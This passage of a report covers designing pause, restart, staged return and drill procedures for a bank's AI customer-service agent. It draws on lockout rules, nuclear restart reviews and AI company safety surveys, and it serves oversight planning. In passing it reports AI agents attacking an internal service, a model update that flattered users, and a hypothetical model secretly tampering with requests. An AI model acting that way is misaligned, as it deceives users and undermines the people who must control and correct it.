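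At the bank, cancelling the agent's credentials is like cutting the power to a machine. The lock is a named hold in the control software. While the hold is in place, the software rejects every restart command, and only the person who placed the hold can release it. A message in the team's chat asking colleagues not to restart the agent is only a tag, because it doesn't block a restart.

The rule has an exception for a worker who has gone home and left a lock behind. The employer may remove the lock, but only under a procedure it has already written down and trained people to follow. J. J. Keller, a publisher of safety-compliance guides, reproduces a letter that lists the minimum steps. The employer must verify that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal when they return to work.

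The bank needs this exception as well, since a manager who pauses the agent at night may be asleep by the time engineers have fixed it. Leaving the agent off for another day would cost $200,000. A colleague should be able to release the hold after trying to phone the manager and reading the reason for the pause. The control page should prompt for that reason just after the pause, so that typing it doesn't delay the stop.

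A factory mechanic knows when their own arm is out of the machine, but the manager who paused the agent may not know whether it is fixed. Restarting the agent should therefore require both the manager's release and someone else's confirmation that the repair worked.

### What a restart decision needs

In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. An operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure. The plant restarted, and the automatic system failed again three days after the first failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with its *Generic Letter 83-28*, which covers the reviews that plants must carry out after an unscheduled shutdown. These reviews are meant to ensure that, before restarting, operators fully understand what caused the shutdown and how the safety equipment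 behaved. The NRC also wanted each plant's procedures to state the criteria for a restart, the authority of the people involved in the review, and when an independent review is needed.

OpenAI made a similar mistake when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July without knowing why its agents had attacked an internal service. But the bank can't always meet the nuclear standard, because a language model may give bad mortgage advice for reasons that nobody can trace. The bank can sometimes find out where the fault occurs instead. If the bad advice appears only in mortgage enquiries, and only under this week's instructions, the bank can restart everything else.

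NIST, the US standards institute, covers deactivation in item 2.4 of *Manage*, part of a guide to its voluntary framework for AI risk. It recommends that organisations set criteria for redeployment, look for the root cause of each deactivation and preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review. It also recommends that they retire components they can't update to meet the criteria, but keep them for examination. NIST leaves the criteria to each organisation. It is revising the framework, so this advice may change.

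At the bank, someone should copy the logs, the instructions, the model's version number and the queue of refunds before anyone repairs anything, since a repair may overwrite them. The engineer can then test the fix by repeating the conversations that went wrong and running new ones. If the flaw affected one conversation in a hundred, about 300 tests without a fault are enough, because an unrepaired agent would pass all 300 only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If it affected one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 random tests, which is impractical, so the engineer has to find a way to trigger the flaw deliberately.

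The risk officer should approve the restart based on the engineer's evidence, and a named deputy should do so when the officer is away. O'Brien and colleagues recommend involving outside testers in serious cases and setting an extremely high bar for restarting a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also warn that contracts promising customers a minimum amount of running time can put pressure on a developer to restart a dangerous model, and suggest that these contracts exempt exceptional cases.

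### Returning in stages

A restart doesn't have to restore everything at once. O'Brien and colleagues point to vaccine trials, where a safety board that has investigated a sick participant can recommend restarting, staying stopped, or starting slowly with more testing. The bank can start slowly by using its throttle and its restrictions in reverse:

| Stage | What the agent does | When it moves on |
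|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handles 5% of conversations, and an employee approves every refund | After 300 conversations without the fault |
| 2 | Handles half of all conversations, and can refund up to $50 alone | After a day without the fault |
| 3 | Handles every conversation, with its usual $200 limit | This is normal service |

The first stage handles as many requests from real customers as there were tests, because customers ask things that testers don't think of. At 5% of normal traffic, this stage takes about seven hours and costs around $55,000 in lost service, which is worth paying after a real flaw but not after a false alarm.

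Anthropic restored its models in stages, and customers who use Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than those who use Anthropic's own products. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic does not give safety as the reason for this limit and may have been rationing computing capacity. It reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

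The standard for ending the suspension was much less clear than the stages. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but a developer could not test a repair against that description.

### How a hard restart discourages stopping

In 1994 the company running the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska shut it down because of safety concerns. The company then needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to restart it, according to *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Outside approval is a reasonable precaution for a reactor, but a company that expects to lose control of the restart has a reason to delay the shutdown.

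Suppose the bank takes three days to approve any restart. A full stop then costs $600,000 instead of $200,000, and an engineer with only an off switch should wait until the chance of a flaw reaches 60%, up from 20%. An engineer who also has the refund switch should never stop the agent, because disabling refunds costs at most $330,000 even when the flaw is certain. A strict restart rule can therefore leave engineers with no reason to use the strongest control, even if the rules on stopping stay the same.

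A staged return removes most of this effect. If the agent can return after an hour with refunds disabled, and each day without refunds costs $30,000, the same three days cost about $97,000. Pausing is then worthwhile at a chance of about 14%, even allowing for wrong advice the agent might still give.

The bank should also make the approval match what the review finds:

| What the review finds | Who may restart | How the agent returns |
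|---|---|---|
| The alarm was false | The person who paused the agent | Immediately and in full |
| The problem is confined to refunds | Two of the engineer, manager and risk officer | Immediately, without refunds |
| The agent had a wider flaw, which the engineer has fixed | The risk officer, once the person who paused it releases the hold | In stages |
| The agent got into a system it had no permission to use | The risk officer and an executive | In stages, with new credentials |

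The product owner can argue for a restart but can't order one. A cautious risk officer may keep a healthy agent offline too long, so the product owner should be able to appeal to an executive who doesn't run the product. The person who placed the hold should be able to object in writing before the executive decides.

### What AI companies have published about drills

No AI company seems to have published the results of a shutdown drill. The most direct evidence comes from a survey in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute asked companies whether, in the past 12 months, they had tested a rapid worldwide rollback, tested throttling a model or restricting its capabilities, and held at least one full live emergency drill.

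Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai ticked all of these boxes. It had also reported a live drill the year before, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025). Anthropic referred readers to its published policies, and the index shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta. Instead of a drill, OpenAI mentioned its real rollback of a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users.

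These answers reveal little about how well the arrangements work, because a ticked box doesn't show how quickly staff responded or what went wrong. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had on-call rotas, response leads and escalation thresholds. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI's plans may have been meant mainly for models already in public use, but a drill on a research system might have exposed the gap.

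### A drill at three in the morning

O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary emergency that the bank can adapt. Soon after 1 a.m. a model starts giving answers unrelated to customers' requests, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The company later finds that the model itself was doing the tampering, so it doesn't bring back older versions until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

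For the bank's drill, an observer prepares a copy of the agent with invented customers and a test payment system. The drill uses the real telephones, staff accounts and permissions because it is meant to test them. OSHA requires someone other than the people who use a lockout procedure to inspect it at least once a year. Similarly, the bank's observer should not be one of the three people who can pause the agent.

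| Time | What happens | What the observer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Twelve planted conversations set off the alarm. The on-call engineer has agreed not to answer | Whether the call passes to the manager after five minutes |
| 3:07 | The manager answers and opens the control page | Whether the page shows enough to make a decision |
| 3:12 | The manager disables refunds while a $180 refund is in progress | Whether the customer receives the money exactly once and the records match |
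| 3:20 | The agent starts giving wrong advice too, and the manager pauses it | Whether its sub-agents and the overnight refund program stop as well |
| 3:25 | The manager calls the developer's night line to ask whether the model has changed | How long it takes to reach someone who knows |
| 3:40 | The manager uses break-glass access to return to an approved version | Whether the access works, and whether it alerts the others |
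| 4:20 | The manager's one-hour pause runs out | Whether a second person has extended it |
| 9:00 | The product owner tries to restart the agent | Whether the software refuses |

The manager should not know that this is a drill until after the pause. Otherwise the bank would measure how quickly people respond when they expect a call.

This drill exposes a fault in the bank's rules. When the engineer is absent, the manager needs the risk officer's agreement to keep the agent paused for more than an hour. If the officer can be reached 80% of the time, the agent restarts by itself on one in five such nights, while the manager still believes it is faulty. The pause should end automatically only if a second person has looked at the problem and decided not to extend the pause.

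Testing a copy can't show that the controls work on the real system, so the bank should also pause the live agent for ten minutes once a year, at a quiet hour. This would cost at most about $1,400.

### Measuring the arrangement

The bank can judge its arrangement with a few figures each quarter. The examples here are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to authorised action | Time when the control took effect, minus time of the alarm | 6, 8, 9, 12 and 95 minutes |
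| Controls exercised | Combinations of role and control that staff used successfully, divided by all that exist | 12 of 17, or 71% |
| Stops broader than needed | Stops where a narrower one would have contained the problem, divided by all stops made for a real problem | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| Missed stops | Real or planted hazards that nobody stopped, divided by all of them | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| Break-glass use | Emergency uses per month, and their share of all uses of the controls | 2 of 40, or 5% |
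| Repeat stops | Restarts followed within a week by another stop for the same cause, divided by all restarts | 1 of 20, or 5% |

The bank should report the median and longest response times. The average in the example is 26 minutes, which describes none of the five alarms. The bank should also count alarms that led to no action separately, because leaving them out would make the response look faster than it was.

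The 17 combinations come from the bank's table of permissions. The refund switch counts once for each role because it may work for the engineer and fail for the manager. Staff can practise permanent withdrawal on the copy.

Missed stops are the hardest to count. The bank's monitor misses about one serious case in every 100,000 conversations, so reading 1,000 conversations at random would uncover one only about 1% of the time. The bank can get a rough but usable estimate by planting 50 faulty conversations. If staff and software miss five, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. There are even fewer full drills, and the bank would pass ten in a row 5% of the time even if it missed 26% of such emergencies.

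The figures become more useful when the reviewer also asks what the person could have done instead:

| Result | What it points to | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stops are too broad, and the person had no narrower control | Controls that are too coarse | Add the missing control and repeat the drill |
| The person sees the problem but spends time finding out who may act | Unclear authority | Name one person, change nothing else and repeat the drill |
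| People act quickly in drills but slowly in real incidents | Bad incentives | Change who reviews stops, and compare later incidents |
| People often use break-glass access for the same action | A role without a permission it needs | Add the permission and see whether the use falls |

If people stop the system more reliably in drills than in real incidents, that is a good sign that they fear the consequences of stopping, because nobody loses a bonus over a drill. Real problems may also be harder to recognise than planted ones, so the reviewer should compare drills and incidents where the evidence was similarly clear. A high share of missed stops doesn't identify a cause by itself, because all three explanations predict it.

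None of these figures should become a target. If managers reward a low share of broad stops, staff can achieve it most easily by stopping less often. The bank should therefore compare that figure with the share of missed stops. If the share of broad stops falls while the share of missed stops rises, staff have become more hesitant to stop rather than more precise.

Drills could also provide the experiment that research on coarse controls lacks. A large bank could run a drill in which all staff get the same ambiguous alarm, but half have only an off switch and the other half also have a refund switch. If the extra option had as large an effect as it did on Vidmar's mock jurors, about 20 people in each group would probably be enough to show it.
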